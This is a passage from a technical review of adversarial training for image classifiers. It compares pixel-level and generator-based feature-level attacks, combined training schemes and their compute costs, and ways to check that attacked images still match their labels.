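One reason for caution is that the table covers only one strength of each attack. Kang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on L2 attacks, and it seemed to withstand the elastic attack, which also warps the picture, when the warping was weak. Tests with stronger warping showed that the robustness hadn't carried over. A held-out test at one strength can't distinguish a model that has learned to ignore warping from one that can tolerate only a little of it.

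### Could gradient masking explain the pixel-level result?

The score of 39.4% under PGD is the most surprising result in the table, since the model had never trained on a pixel-level attack. PGD was clearly strong enough to break other models, because those trained on spatial and recolouring attacks scored only 3.1% and 7.3%.

The robustness could be real. Some of the StyleGAN attacks changed the noise numbers, which control fine detail, so they may have had something in common with pixel-level attacks. The robustness could also be gradient masking, where a classifier seems robust because the attack's search fails. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, which gives little guidance if the loss is nearly flat or very jagged around an image. PGD can then miss a change within the limit that would fool the classifier.

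Testers can check for this by giving the attack more steps and more random starting points. They can also raise the limit until an attacker could turn the image into anything, at which point accuracy should fall to zero. Or they can make the attack images on a different classifier. If those images fool the model more often than images made on the model itself, the direct search must be missing images that would fool it. The published table doesn't give the number of steps or the limit of the PGD attack, so the 39.4% is hard to interpret.

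Lin and colleagues trained two classifiers only on changes to StyleGAN's latent, one with a single search step per image and the other with five. Under a one-step pixel attack with a limit of 4/255, these classifiers scored 17.2% and 21.7%, compared with 2.6% for a normal classifier. Under PGD with 50 steps and the same limit, they scored 0.03% and 0.25%. Training on StyleGAN's latent therefore gives practically no protection against pixel-level attacks, although it would have seemed useful if tested only with the one-step attack.

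This makes robustness of this kind look doubtful, though it doesn't refute the LSUN result, because Lin and colleagues used a different dataset and classifier and didn't attack StyleGAN's noise inputs. The 39.4% isn't strong evidence unless it holds up under a stronger attack. The spatial, recolouring and perceptual results could have the same problem, since those attacks also follow gradients.

### Training on both kinds of attack

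Since neither kind of training protected against the other kind of attack, Lin and colleagues combined them. For each training image, their dual training makes one attack on the pixels and another on StyleGAN's latent, and adds the two losses:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\Big\{\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(g(w_i)+\delta),\,y_i\big)+\max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty\le\eta} L\big(f_\theta(g(w_i+\lambda)),\,y_i\big)\Big\}$$

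Here g is StyleGAN, which produces image i from the latent w, and f is the classifier. The limit on the pixel change δ is ε = 4/255, and the limit on the latent change λ is η = 0.02.

They tested the resulting classifier on seven attacks from Kang and colleagues' 2019 paper, none of which were used in training. The table shows percent accuracy on images reproduced by StyleGAN. "Latent" is the classifier trained on five-step attacks on StyleGAN's latent representation.

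| Test attack | Normal | Pixel-level | Latent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 73.3 | 78.1 | 78.0 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 0.0 | 38.9 | 0.3 | 37.9 |
| StyleGAN's latent, 50 steps | 0.3 | 7.2 | 27.5 | 20.5 |
| Fog | 0.0 | 19.8 | 22.4 | 31.8 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 46.4 | 28.4 | 51.2 |
| Elastic | 1.2 | 50.3 | 48.7 | 56.1 |
| Gabor noise | 0.0 | 50.4 | 5.2 | 51.6 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 10.2 | 0.5 | 14.3 |
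| L2 | 1.7 | 42.0 | 5.9 | 51.4 |
| L1 | 0.0 | 21.2 | 14.7 | 29.7 |

Dual training beat pixel-level training on all seven held-out attacks, with an average accuracy of 40.9% compared with 34.3%. It was one point less accurate under PGD and nearly five points more accurate on clean images. Accuracy improved most under fog, by 12 points. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, pixel-level training had helped least against this attack.

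Training on the latent alone averaged only 18.0%. It did about as well as pixel-level training against fog and elastic warping, which change large areas smoothly, but very badly against Gabor noise and JPEG, which add fine texture. This fits Dunn and colleagues' finding that robustness to fine changes and robustness to coarse ones are largely separate. It also suggests that developers should add feature-level attacks to pixel-level training rather than replace pixel-level training with them.

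Dual training shows the classifier two attacked versions of every image instead of one, which is an advantage unrelated to features. Lin and colleagues didn't compare it with training on two different pixel-level attacks. Kang and colleagues trained on L2 and L-infinity attacks together, and their overall score barely changed, so a second attack isn't enough by itself. The benefit also appeared when Lin and colleagues switched to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's predictions on clean and attacked images. The average score over the held-out attacks, excluding L1, which they didn't test with TRADES, rose from 39.0% to 44.3%, although the scores for snow and Gabor noise fell by about a point.

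None of these seven attacks, nor any of the four held-out attacks in the LSUN test, uses an image generator or adds an object to the picture. So the two experiments don't show whether a classifier trained on StyleGAN's attacks would resist BigGAN's patches, a diffusion-based attack or a pasted traffic light, though the proposal needs this kind of transfer most.

### Does the transfer go only one way?

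*Semantic Image Attack for Visual Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines both kinds of change in a single attack. The method uses AttGAN, a generator that edits faces using 15 attributes such as age, smile and lipstick. Each step of the attack uses the gradient to adjust both the attributes and the pixels of the input photo, and AttGAN generates a new face from the result.

They fine-tuned copies of a ResNet-50 that detects whether a person is wearing glasses, each for one epoch on 30,000 attacked CelebA photos. One copy trained on PGD, one on an older attack that changes only attributes, and one on the combined attack. The table gives accuracy in percent on 10,000 test photos.

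| Test attack | No adversarial training | PGD | Attributes only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| One-step pixel attack, 1.5/255 | 74.0 | 86.6 | 77.8 | 94.0 |
| PGD, 1.5/255 | 50.6 | 82.0 | 16.5 | 86.9 |
| Combined, 1.5/255 | 12.6 | 27.9 | 74.0 | 67.1 |
| One-step pixel attack, 4/255 | 22.5 | 22.1 | 41.8 | 45.5 |
| Combined, 4/255 | 4.6 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 12.6 |

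Luo and colleagues conclude that robustness from the combined attack transfers to other attacks, but that robustness from other attacks doesn't transfer to the combined one. The table supports this less well than it first appears. The combined attack already includes pixel changes of up to 1.5/255, so PGD with the same limit isn't really a held-out family for that model. Robustness from training on attributes alone also did transfer to the combined attack, where that model scored 74.0%, higher than the model trained on the combined attack.

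The attributes-only model is the cleaner test of whether feature-level training protects against pixel-level attacks, and here accuracy under PGD fell from 50.6% to 16.5%. Together with Lin and colleagues' results, this makes it unlikely that such training protects reliably.

The models also had little robustness to the combined attack when it could change pixels by 4/255. None got more than 13% right on a yes-or-no question, where random guessing would get 50%. They were fine-tuned for only one epoch, so longer training might help.

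### Training on the average attack or the worst one

If robustness doesn't carry over by itself, a developer can train on several families together. There are two common ways to combine K families, where Sₖ(x) is the set of attacked versions of image x that family k allows. The first averages their losses:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\max_{x'\in S_k(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\Big]$$

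The other uses only the most harmful attack on each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{k}\;\max_{x'\in S_k(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\Big]$$

Dual training belongs to the averaging kind, since adding two losses has the same effect as averaging them, apart from the scale. To see how the choice matters, suppose that a pixel attack on some image gives a loss of 0.4 and a patch attack gives 2.0, and that the developer could change the parameters in two ways:

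| | Pixel attack | Patch attack | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current loss | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| After change A | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| After change B | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Change A gives the lower average, mostly by improving on an attack that the model already handled fairly well, but change B gives the lower worst case. An attacker who can choose the attack would use the patch, against which the model would give the correct class a probability of 15% after change A and 27% after change B.

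Training on the worst attack therefore suits an opponent who picks the best available method, but it has a drawback for feature-level attacks. If one family of attacks sometimes changes what an image shows, those images will tend to have the highest loss because their labels no longer fit. Training on the worst attack would then repeatedly select these mislabeled images, whereas averaging over attacks would reduce their influence.

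Test scores involve the same choice. The later version of ImageNet-UA, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, averages a model's accuracy over the attacks. A model that scores 60% under each of two attacks averages 60%, but its accuracy against an attacker who can use either one on each image could be anywhere from 60%, if both attacks succeed on the same images, down to 20%, if they succeed on entirely different images.

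### What joint training costs

In their 2019 experiments, Kang and colleagues used the worst-attack rule from Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh, whose 2019 work they also cite for the conclusion that existing defences scale poorly to several attacks. Their own results support that conclusion. Training on L-infinity and L2 attacks together barely helped. Training on L-infinity and L1 attacks together did worse than training on L1 alone at the same strength, especially when the attacks were strong. Training on L-infinity and elastic attacks together never scored as well as training on moderate elastic attacks alone. The elastic pairing is more relevant here because it mixes a pixel-level attack with a change of shape.

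In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) applied several changes to the same image, one after another. Their attack can shift the hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, rotate the image by up to 10 degrees, and add an L-infinity perturbation at any point in the sequence. It uses PGD to find the most harmful setting for each change, and it can also search for the most harmful order. Order affected the success rate against a pixel-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Shifting the hue before the L-infinity attack succeeded on 72.3% of the images the model had originally classified correctly, while the reverse order succeeded on 64.6%.

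They fine-tuned a pixel-trained ResNet-50 on all six changes in random order. The table shows ImageNet accuracy in percent, with an L-infinity limit of 4/255.

| Test attack | Normal | Pixel-level | All six changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 62.4 | 60.0 |
| Hue only | 50.9 | 38.1 | 51.0 |
| All changes except L-infinity | 20.6 | 9.0 | 38.9 |
| L-infinity only (AutoAttack) | 0.0 | 28.9 | 20.9 |
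| All six | 0.0 | 2.8 | 11.8 |

Compared with pixel-level training, training on all six changes raised accuracy by 30 points against the five hand-coded changes but lowered it by 8 points under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy fell by 2.4 points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on which attacks the developer expects. Pixel-level training alone again lowered accuracy against the hand-coded changes, from the normal model's 20.6% to 9.0%.

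The trade-off was milder in Lin and colleagues' dual training, which lost only one point under PGD. But it scored seven points lower against attacks on StyleGAN's latent than the model trained on those attacks alone.

Hsiung and colleagues also show that resisting each family of attack separately isn't enough. The model trained on all six changes kept at least 51% accuracy against any one of the hand-coded changes, 38.9% against all five together, and 11.8% when the attacker also added an L-infinity perturbation. An attacker who can edit a photo's features can usually alter its pixels as well. All the attacks in this test appeared in training, so the test provides no evidence about held-out families.

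The researchers also used CIFAR-10 to test how much the search contributes. Under the five hand-coded changes, a pixel-trained model scored 8.1%. Applying random changes to the training images in advance, then running ordinary adversarial training on them, raised the score to 47.5%. Searching for harmful changes during training raised it to 67.8%. Random changes therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the gain, at least for attacks with only a few settings, where random choices can cover much of the range.

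### Natural changes

A classifier that does better on unfamiliar photos is useful even if nobody attacks it. Poursaeed and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish cars from cats on LSUN photos and tested it on ImageNet photos of both. Training on StyleGAN attacks raised accuracy from 91.4% to 92.0% on ImageNet and from 94.2% to 94.7% on LSUN. The gain carried over to another dataset, but it is small, and distinguishing cars from cats is an easy task.

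Lin and colleagues trained their classifiers only on StyleGAN's reproductions of photos, which differed slightly from the originals. When they tested the classifiers on the original photos, the normal classifier's accuracy dropped from 74.7% to 67.2%. The accuracy of the classifier trained on one-step attacks on StyleGAN's latent dropped only from 80.8% to 79.2%. This is a sizable benefit, although a developer would normally avoid the problem by training on real photos.

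The advantage of dual training over pixel-level training also held on attacked real photos, with averages of 41.3% and 35.1% over six held-out attacks. (These averages leave out L1, because the published L1 scores of all four adversarially trained models are the same for real photos as for reproductions, to two decimal places. That looks like a copying error.)

*Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports the broadest test of natural image changes, using models trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The training method uses VQGAN, a generator with a fixed codebook of visual building blocks (16,384 in the main version). VQGAN divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, finds the codebook entry that best matches each block's latent, and rebuilds the image from those entries.

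Their method, discrete adversarial training, works as follows:

1. Rebuild the training photo with VQGAN.
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the rebuilt pixels.
3. Add a small multiple of that gradient to the original photo.
4. Pass the result through VQGAN again, which now picks different codebook entries for some blocks.
5. Train the classifier on this second rebuilt image, with the photo's original label.

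With the default step size, about 3.8% of the entries change, or roughly 30 of the 784 in a 224 × 224 image. Whether this counts as a feature-level attack is debatable. The changes follow the object's structure more closely than pixel noise does, but a person might struggle to say what has changed.

Mao and colleagues tested models on six sets of altered or newly collected images. ImageNet-A contains difficult photos, ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. ImageNet-V2 has new photos similar to the original ones, and Stylized-ImageNet replaces the textures in photos with those of paintings. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions. The ImageNet-C column shows an error score, so lower is better, while the other columns show accuracy in percent. All the models in the table are ResNet-50s.

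| Training | ImageNet | A | V2 | R | Sketch | Stylized | C (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76.1 | 0.0 | 63.2 | 36.2 | 24.1 | 7.4 | 76.7 |
| Pixel-level, 4/255 | 63.9 | 2.3 | 51.4 | 38.3 | 20.9 | 11.7 | 85.1 |
| Rebuilt photos, no attack | 76.4 | 3.2 | 64.7 | 38.4 | 24.6 | 8.8 | 76.3 |
| Random changes to entries | 76.5 | 3.0 | 64.8 | 40.2 | 26.2 | 9.9 | 74.7 |
| Discrete adversarial training | 76.5 | 4.4 | 65.0 | 41.9 | 27.3 | 10.8 | 74.2 |

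Discrete adversarial training improved every score over normal training, without the heavy loss of clean accuracy that pixel-level training caused. But replacing the same share of entries at random gave between 65% and 85% of the improvement on each of the six sets. Most of the benefit therefore came from showing the classifier varied, slightly altered pictures, and a smaller part from searching for mistakes. (The normal ResNet-50's 0.0% on ImageNet-A overstates its weakness, because the creators of that set chose photos that a ResNet-50 gets wrong.)

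Larger attack steps made performance worse on clean and corrupted images. When the attack changed 13% of the entries, accuracy under a one-step pixel attack rose from 30.7% to 36.2%, but clean accuracy fell to 74.3% and the ImageNet-C error rose to 77.3, which is worse than with normal training. A developer who wants robustness to both pixel attacks and image corruptions may have to train with fairly weak attacks, at least with a ResNet-50. Vision transformers were much less sensitive to the step size.

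Vision transformers also gained more. Discrete adversarial training raised a standard vision transformer's accuracy from 19.0% to 30.2% on ImageNet-A and from 39.5% to 47.3% on ImageNet-R, and reduced its ImageNet-C error from 54.5 to 44.7. The transformer improved on every type of corruption, while the ResNet-50 had got worse on images with fog or low contrast. However, Pyramid Adversarial Training, a form of pixel-level training designed for transformers, nearly matched these results. It equalled discrete adversarial training on ImageNet-R, beat it on drawings, and was clearly worse only on ImageNet-A and Stylized-ImageNet.

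With a much larger transformer that already scored 86.9% on ImageNet, most of the gains shrank to between 0.3 and 1.5 points, and the ImageNet-C error fell by 2.5. The exception was Stylized-ImageNet, where accuracy rose from 26.4% to 32.8%. The smaller gains matter for the proposal because developers who can afford the extra training are likely to start from strong models.

Mao and colleagues found similar benefits for four small object detectors. Average precision rose by 0.1 to 0.9 points on ordinary photos and by 1.8 to 2.2 points on corrupted ones. Their classifiers also became more robust to two held-out attacks with no pixel limit, one that removes detail from the image and one that shifts colours in ways that are hard to see. Robustness improved under AutoAttack too, but only with limits of up to 1/255, a quarter of the usual limit for ImageNet.

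Natural changes also include shifts in how common each class is. Luo and colleagues trained a glasses detector from scratch on 30,000 faces, only 1% of which wore glasses, and tested it on an even mix. Adding images from their combined attack raised accuracy from 90.2% to 94.3%, while giving more weight to the rare class raised it only to 91.8%. For detecting a fringe, the attack images raised accuracy from 62.7% to 70.1%. The combined attack's lead over the other methods shrank considerably when training started from classifiers already trained on more data.

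## How much computation does it take?

Training on feature-level attacks can take from a few times to hundreds of times as much computation as ordinary training. The amount depends mostly on how many steps each search for an attack takes and how large the generator is. A developer can avoid much of this computation by reusing attacks, but loses some of the benefit of attacking the current model.

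### The cost of one training update

Let c be the cost of one forward and backward pass through the classifier for one image. The forward pass computes the answer, and the backward pass computes the gradients. Ordinary training needs one such pass per image. A pixel-level attack with K steps needs K more, one for each gradient, so the cost per image is about (K + 1)c. With the three steps that are common on ImageNet, training costs about four times as much as usual. (This slightly overstates the cost, since the attack steps don't need gradients for the classifier's parameters.)

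A feature-level attack also has to run the generator at every step and carry the gradient back through it to the generator's latent. If a forward and backward pass through the generator costs g, and the generator has to run D times to make one picture, the cost per image is about

$$(K+1)\,c + K D\,g$$

A GAN generates an image in one pass, so D is 1. For a diffusion model, D is the number of denoising steps. If g is five times c and the attack takes ten steps, training with a GAN takes 61c of computation per image, and training with a diffusion model with ten denoising steps takes 511c. These multiples of c are smaller for a very large classifier, because c grows while g stays the same. Attacks without a generator, such as hand-coded colour changes, don't have the second term.

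### Attacking all of ImageNet

Dunn and colleagues report that a typical search in their attack on BigGAN's layers took on the order of 100 steps and one minute on a single V100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU from 2017. At that rate, attacking each of the 1.28 million images in ImageNet's training set once would take about 21,000 GPU-hours, or 2.4 years on one GPU. Generating new attacks for every pass of a 90-pass training run, a common length for ImageNet, would take about 220 GPU-years.

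Both of the original figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, so this one is too. One pass would take 0.8 GPU-years if a typical search took 20 seconds, and 7.3 GPU-years if it took three minutes.

The researchers also built the attack to evaluate classifiers, and speed matters less for evaluation. Their generator drew images of 512 × 512 pixels, although many classifiers take only 224 × 224. A generator for 256 × 256 images draws a quarter as many pixels and might need about a quarter of the computation. They also aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing any mistake. When Poursaeed and colleagues changed StyleGAN's style numbers on LSUN photos, their targeted attacks took 9.1 steps on average and their untargeted ones took 6.8.

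### Newer hardware and newer generators

The same attack runs faster on newer GPUs. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has about eight times the V100's peak speed for half-precision arithmetic, though programs rarely speed up that much. If the attack ran four times as fast, one pass over ImageNet would take about 5,300 GPU-hours.

Newer generators increase the computation. The diffusion attack by Jiang and colleagues takes ten search steps, each with ten denoising steps. That makes 100 forward and backward passes through the denoising network, about as many generator passes as Dunn and colleagues' attack needed, and the network is the large one in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The attack also decodes intermediate pictures and runs the classifier on them. A developer could save each photo's tuned weights and latent and reuse them throughout training, but would have to rerun the search as the classifier changed.

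Computing an exact gradient also takes a lot of memory, because it depends on the intermediate results of all the denoising steps. Jiang and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this. Gradient checkpointing stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, which saves memory but takes longer. Skip gradient omits the backward pass through the denoising steps and approximates the gradient at the start by multiplying the gradient at the finished latent by a constant. With a ResNet-50 as the guide, the checkpointed attack fooled other classifiers 88.0% of the time and the skip-gradient version 75.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the skip-gradient version used 50 denoising steps instead of ten.

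Searching a diffusion model that makes a picture in one to four steps would take much less computation. However, these attacks work partly by nudging the image during denoising, and fewer steps leave fewer chances to do so. Jiang and colleagues found that their attack became less successful with fewer than ten denoising steps. A fast generator may therefore need a different search method, or more search steps, which would offset some of the computation saved.

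### Why demanding attacks take longer

Casper and colleagues warned that attacks become slower and less reliable when they have to meet several requirements at once, and their loss function suggests why.

Finding a universal attack requires averaging gradients over many photos, and only a small fraction of the perturbations that work on one photo work on all of them. This may be why the researchers found universal channel attacks so much harder to make than single-image ones.

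Making an attack resist transformations adds more variation to average over. It also rules out patterns that blur or rotation would destroy, which are often the easiest for an optimiser to find.

A disguised patch has to make the classifier output "fly" when the patch is a small part of a scene, but not when it fills the image. These goals conflict directly, so giving the disguise terms more weight can make the attack weaker.

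Failed searches increase the computation needed for each usable attack. If a search takes s units of computation and a fraction p of the results are usable, each usable attack takes s/p units. If extra requirements double the length of a search and reduce the usable share from a half to a tenth, each usable attack takes ten times as much computation, not counting the work of checking what the images show.

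Training doesn't always need all these properties. If nobody is likely to print the patches, the developer can drop most of the transformations. Disguise is harder to drop because a patch that looks like a fly could make the label "bee" questionable. Universality is also optional, but it lets a developer use one attack on many images.

### Fewer steps

On 1,000 randomly chosen images, the average number of steps in Poursaeed and colleagues' attacks ranged from 3.7, for untargeted changes to StyleGAN's noise numbers on LSUN, to 9.1, for targeted changes to the style numbers. If an attack on BigGAN needed seven steps, at Dunn and colleagues' speed of about 0.6 seconds per step, one pass over ImageNet would take about 1,500 GPU-hours instead of 21,000.

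Running fewer attack steps saves computation but makes the attacks weaker. Poursaeed and colleagues stopped each attack as soon as the classifier made a mistake, and they note that further steps would give stronger attacks. A classifier trained only on weak attacks may fail against an attacker who searches for longer, as Mądry and colleagues found for one-step pixel attacks.

The saving may also shrink during training if more searches reach the ten-step cap, since those searches use ten steps without producing an image. If half the searches fail this way and the rest take seven steps on average, each usable image requires an average of 17 steps.

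Relaxing the limit on perturbation size more quickly lets Dunn and colleagues' method find a mistake in fewer steps, but the perturbation tends to be larger, so the picture is more likely to stop matching its label.

### Attacks made in advance

Making one attack per image before training starts takes 2.4 GPU-years in total, based on Dunn and colleagues' figures, while making new attacks on every pass takes 2.4 GPU-years per pass. The drawback of reusing attacks is that the classifier may resist new ones less well than the old ones, as Jain and colleagues' rendering experiments showed. Making new attacks every ten passes would be a compromise, taking about 22 GPU-years for a 90-pass run.

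Casper and colleagues tested adversarial training with attacks made in advance. The 15 sets contained 7,680 attacked images in total, about 0.6% as many images as ImageNet's training set. The entire project took less than 400 GPU-hours, mostly on K80s, which are older and slower than V100s. The test therefore gives little idea of whether the method is practical at full scale.

To attack real photos through a GAN, a developer first has to find the latent that reproduces each photo. This has to be done only once per photo, even when the attacks are fresh. Poursaeed and colleagues call this step computationally prohibitive for large datasets, and avoid it by attacking pictures that StyleGAN generates from random numbers. At a minute per photo, finding the latents for ImageNet would take 21,000 GPU-hours, or about 240 for each pass of a 90-pass run. That is small compared with the compute needed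 to search for attacks, so it seems a weak reason to give up real photos if the developer has enough compute for fresh attacks.

### One patch for many images

Universal patches offer the largest savings. Suppose the search for a patch takes N steps, tries the patch on B photos at each step, and yields a patch that the developer then pastes into m training images. The generator draws the patch only once per step, however many photos there are, so the cost per training image is about

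$$\frac{N\,(g + B\,c)}{m} + c$$

With 1,000 steps, 16 photos per step and g again equal to 5c, the search takes 21,000c of computation. Spread over 10,000 training images, it adds 2.1c per image, for a total of 3.1c per image. Ordinary three-step pixel-level training takes more, at 4c per image.

Casper and colleagues' records give a rough check on how much computation real patches take. They made 1,750 disguised universal patches to compare seven versions of their method. Their whole project took less than 400 GPU-hours, so each patch took less than 14 GPU-minutes on average, including failed attempts. At that rate, a library of one patch for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take less than 230 GPU-hours. Remaking the library after each of 90 passes would take less than 21,000 GPU-hours, about as much as a single pass with a separate attack on each image.

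But a universal patch is rarely the most harmful change for any particular photo, so this approach moves further from the worst case in the min-max objective. The developer would also have to replace the 1,000 patches before the classifier memorised them, and it isn't known how often. The approach also saves the most computation for patches that go straight into existing photos, because reusing a region or channel attack still takes a forward pass through the generator for every image.

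### Adding defences one at a time

A developer can also start from a classifier that already resists some attacks and fine-tune it on new ones. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, tested this for a defender who learns of new attacks over time and wants to respond quickly without losing earlier protection. (The lead author, Sihui Dai, is not the Dai who led *AdvDiff*.)

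The method starts with 100 passes of adversarial training on one attack. Whenever a new attack appears, it fine-tunes the model for ten passes. Each batch of images uses only one of the known attacks, so the time per batch doesn't grow with the number of attacks. The probability of choosing an attack is proportional to the model's recent average loss on it, so the model trains most often on the attacks it handles worst.

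Both stages add a penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\;\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\big\|h(x')-h(x_i)\big\|_2$$

Here h(x) is the model's list of class scores before it turns them into probabilities, S(xᵢ) is the set of changes the current attack can make to image i, m is the number of images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is high when an attack can move the scores far from those of the clean image. To save time, the method searches for the largest such movement with a single step.

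Dai and colleagues justify the penalty with a theorem. It states that the gap between the model's losses under two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of the distances each attack can move the scores, plus a sampling error. If neither attack can move the scores far, the two losses must be close. But training on one attack directly reduces only that attack's distance, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that an unfamiliar attack will also move the scores less. Experiments have to show whether it does.

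In the main experiment, a classifier for CIFAR-10 learned to resist L2 attacks, then spatial warping, then L-infinity attacks, then recolouring. The next table compares the final model with models trained from scratch on all four attacks. The union score is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under all four.

| Training | Clean (%) | Average over attacks (%) | Union (%) | Hours |
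|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, worst attack on each image | 84.3 | 54.2 | 37.4 | 61.1 |
| From scratch, average over attacks | 87.8 | 54.5 | 30.4 | 51.6 |
| From scratch, one random attack per batch | 86.3 | 54.3 | 30.8 | 13.2 |
| One attack at a time, with the penalty | 87.6 | 58.9 | 34.9 | 26.9 |

The continual method took less than half as long as training on the worst attack, and scored 2.5 points lower on the union. But it took twice as long as training from scratch with a random attack per batch, so its total cost is not the lowest. (An appendix gives 11.2 hours for the initial training instead of 17.2, which would bring the total down to about 21.)

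Its main advantage is that each update for a new attack took only about three hours. Dai and colleagues estimate that retraining from scratch after every new attack would have taken 44 hours in total.

Adding the penalty when training on L2 attacks alone doubled the initial training time but raised the model's union score from 1.2% to 31.3%. The penalty also reduced forgetting. When the researchers fine-tuned only on spatial warping, accuracy under L2 attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.5% without the penalty, and from 69.8% to 62.2% with it. A version that takes less computation replaces the search in the penalty with random noise. This helped against unfamiliar attacks when used in the initial training, but generally did harm during fine-tuning.

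The results were less favourable on other datasets. On ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, the continual method took about 3.6 hours in total and reached a union score of 42.6%. Training from scratch on the worst attack took 14.6 hours and reached 55.3%. Fine-tuning saves time, but it may reduce robustness a lot on photos like ImageNet's. On CIFAR-100, the penalty generally didn't improve on plain fine-tuning.

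None of these experiments used attacks that rely on an image generator, where the savings could matter more. Suppose a developer fine-tuned a pixel-trained ImageNet classifier for ten passes through the data, used feature-level attacks in half the batches, and needed seven steps per attack at Dunn and colleagues' speed. The attacks would take about 7,500 V100-hours, or five days on 64 V100s. Ten passes may not be enough for the classifier to learn to resist the much wider range of changes a generator can make, and the searches would probably take longer as the classifier improved.

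## How are images checked to still show what their label says?

A developer can limit how far an attack changes an image, ask people what the result shows, or have another model judge it. People are the most reliable, but they are too slow to check new attacks on every pass through a large dataset. Another model is faster, but it tends to fail on the images that most need checking, because an attack that fools one model often fools others.

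### What a wrong label teaches

A pixel limit of 4/255 is so small that labels stay correct without any checking. Larger changes can make them wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) cites a case in which a change of 16/255 made a photo of a cat look like a shower curtain print, and both are ImageNet classes. On the small images of CIFAR-10, changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people. Feature-level attacks have no such safety margin, because a generator that can lengthen a dog's ears can also turn the dog into another breed.

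Suppose an attack changes a photo of a bee so much that it now shows a fly, but the training label is still "bee". The classifier correctly gives "fly" 90% and "bee" 1%. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to a class's score is the predicted probability minus the labelled one, so training pushes the "bee" score up with a strength of 0.99 and the "fly" score down with a strength of 0.90. This trains the classifier to label flies as bees. An ordinary bee photo that the classifier gets right with 90% confidence pushes the "bee" score up with a strength of only 0.10, so the mislabelled picture counts about as much as ten ordinary ones.

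Random labelling errors partly cancel out because they push the model in many directions. Errors from a targeted attack probably don't, because a bee-to-fly attack that changes the image too much always produces a fly labelled "bee".

### Keeping an answer that has become wrong

Tramèr and colleagues call the resulting fault excessive invariance, meaning that a model keeps its answer although the true class has changed. With o(x) again as a person's label and f(x) as the classifier's, they look for an image x* near a correctly classified image x such that

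$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad o(x^*) \neq o(x), \qquad \|x^*-x\| \le \varepsilon$$

where people must also recognise x* as some definite class. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

They tested this on MNIST, the one dataset on which classifiers had become robust to large pixel changes. For each digit, their algorithm took training images of other digits, rotated and shifted them slightly, and used the closest match as a guide for altering the original, without using a classifier. One of the researchers also edited digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and a change counted if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. With an L-infinity limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the automated changes gave 21% of the digits a new label and the manual ones 26%. With a limit of 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

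One of the classifiers was mathematically proven to give the original label to at least 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4. On the automated changes of that size, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the manual ones, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is still correct, because it only guarantees that the classifier's label stays the same, even if a change makes that label wrong.

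A normal classifier agreed with people on 33% of the digits they relabelled at a limit of 0.3, while a classifier trained with PGD at that limit agreed on none. Adding small rotations and shifts to the adversarial training helped somewhat, but with large limits the models still agreed with people less often than a normal classifier did.

These numbers come from handwritten digits and very large limits, so they are weak evidence about photos, but the reasoning also applies to feature-level training. The min-max objective rewards a model for giving the original label to everything in S, so if S contains pictures of another class, a model that meets the objective perfectly must mislabel those pictures. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this by replacing the goldfinch in a photo with a pineapple. A model that resisted every change of that size would have to call the pineapple a goldfinch. The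 L2 size of the change is 19 with pixel values from 0 to 1, or about 4,800 with values from 0 to 255, which matches the largest L2 limit in Kang and colleagues' training experiments.

### Reasons to discard an image

An attack image can be unsuitable for training in several ways, which need different checks:

- The attack fails, and the classifier still gives the right answer. The image does no harm but teaches little. Running the classifier is enough to find these.
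- The image looks unrealistic. Its label may still be perfectly clear.
- The true class has changed. The developer can discard the image or, if people agree on what it now shows, train on it with the new label, which should also counteract excessive invariance.
- An added patch resembles the target class. The original object is still there, but the classifier's "wrong" answer is partly right.

Researchers disagree about how much realism matters. Poursaeed and colleagues used their ten-step cap to keep unrealistic images out of training. Dunn and colleagues argue that an image only has to belong unambiguously to its class, though they were evaluating classifiers, not training them. In Poursaeed and colleagues' tests, workers took 74.7% of ordinary StyleGAN pictures for real photos, and 70.8% of those with attacked style numbers. In a separate test, the label was right for almost all style-attacked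 images, so a developer who discarded everything that looked fake would lose many usable images.

Resemblance to the target is harder to judge, as with the pufferfish patch disguised as a crane. Casper and colleagues point out that people see the target class in a patch much more easily when they know the target. People who check patches should therefore say what they see before learning the target, and view the patch at the size it will have in the training image.

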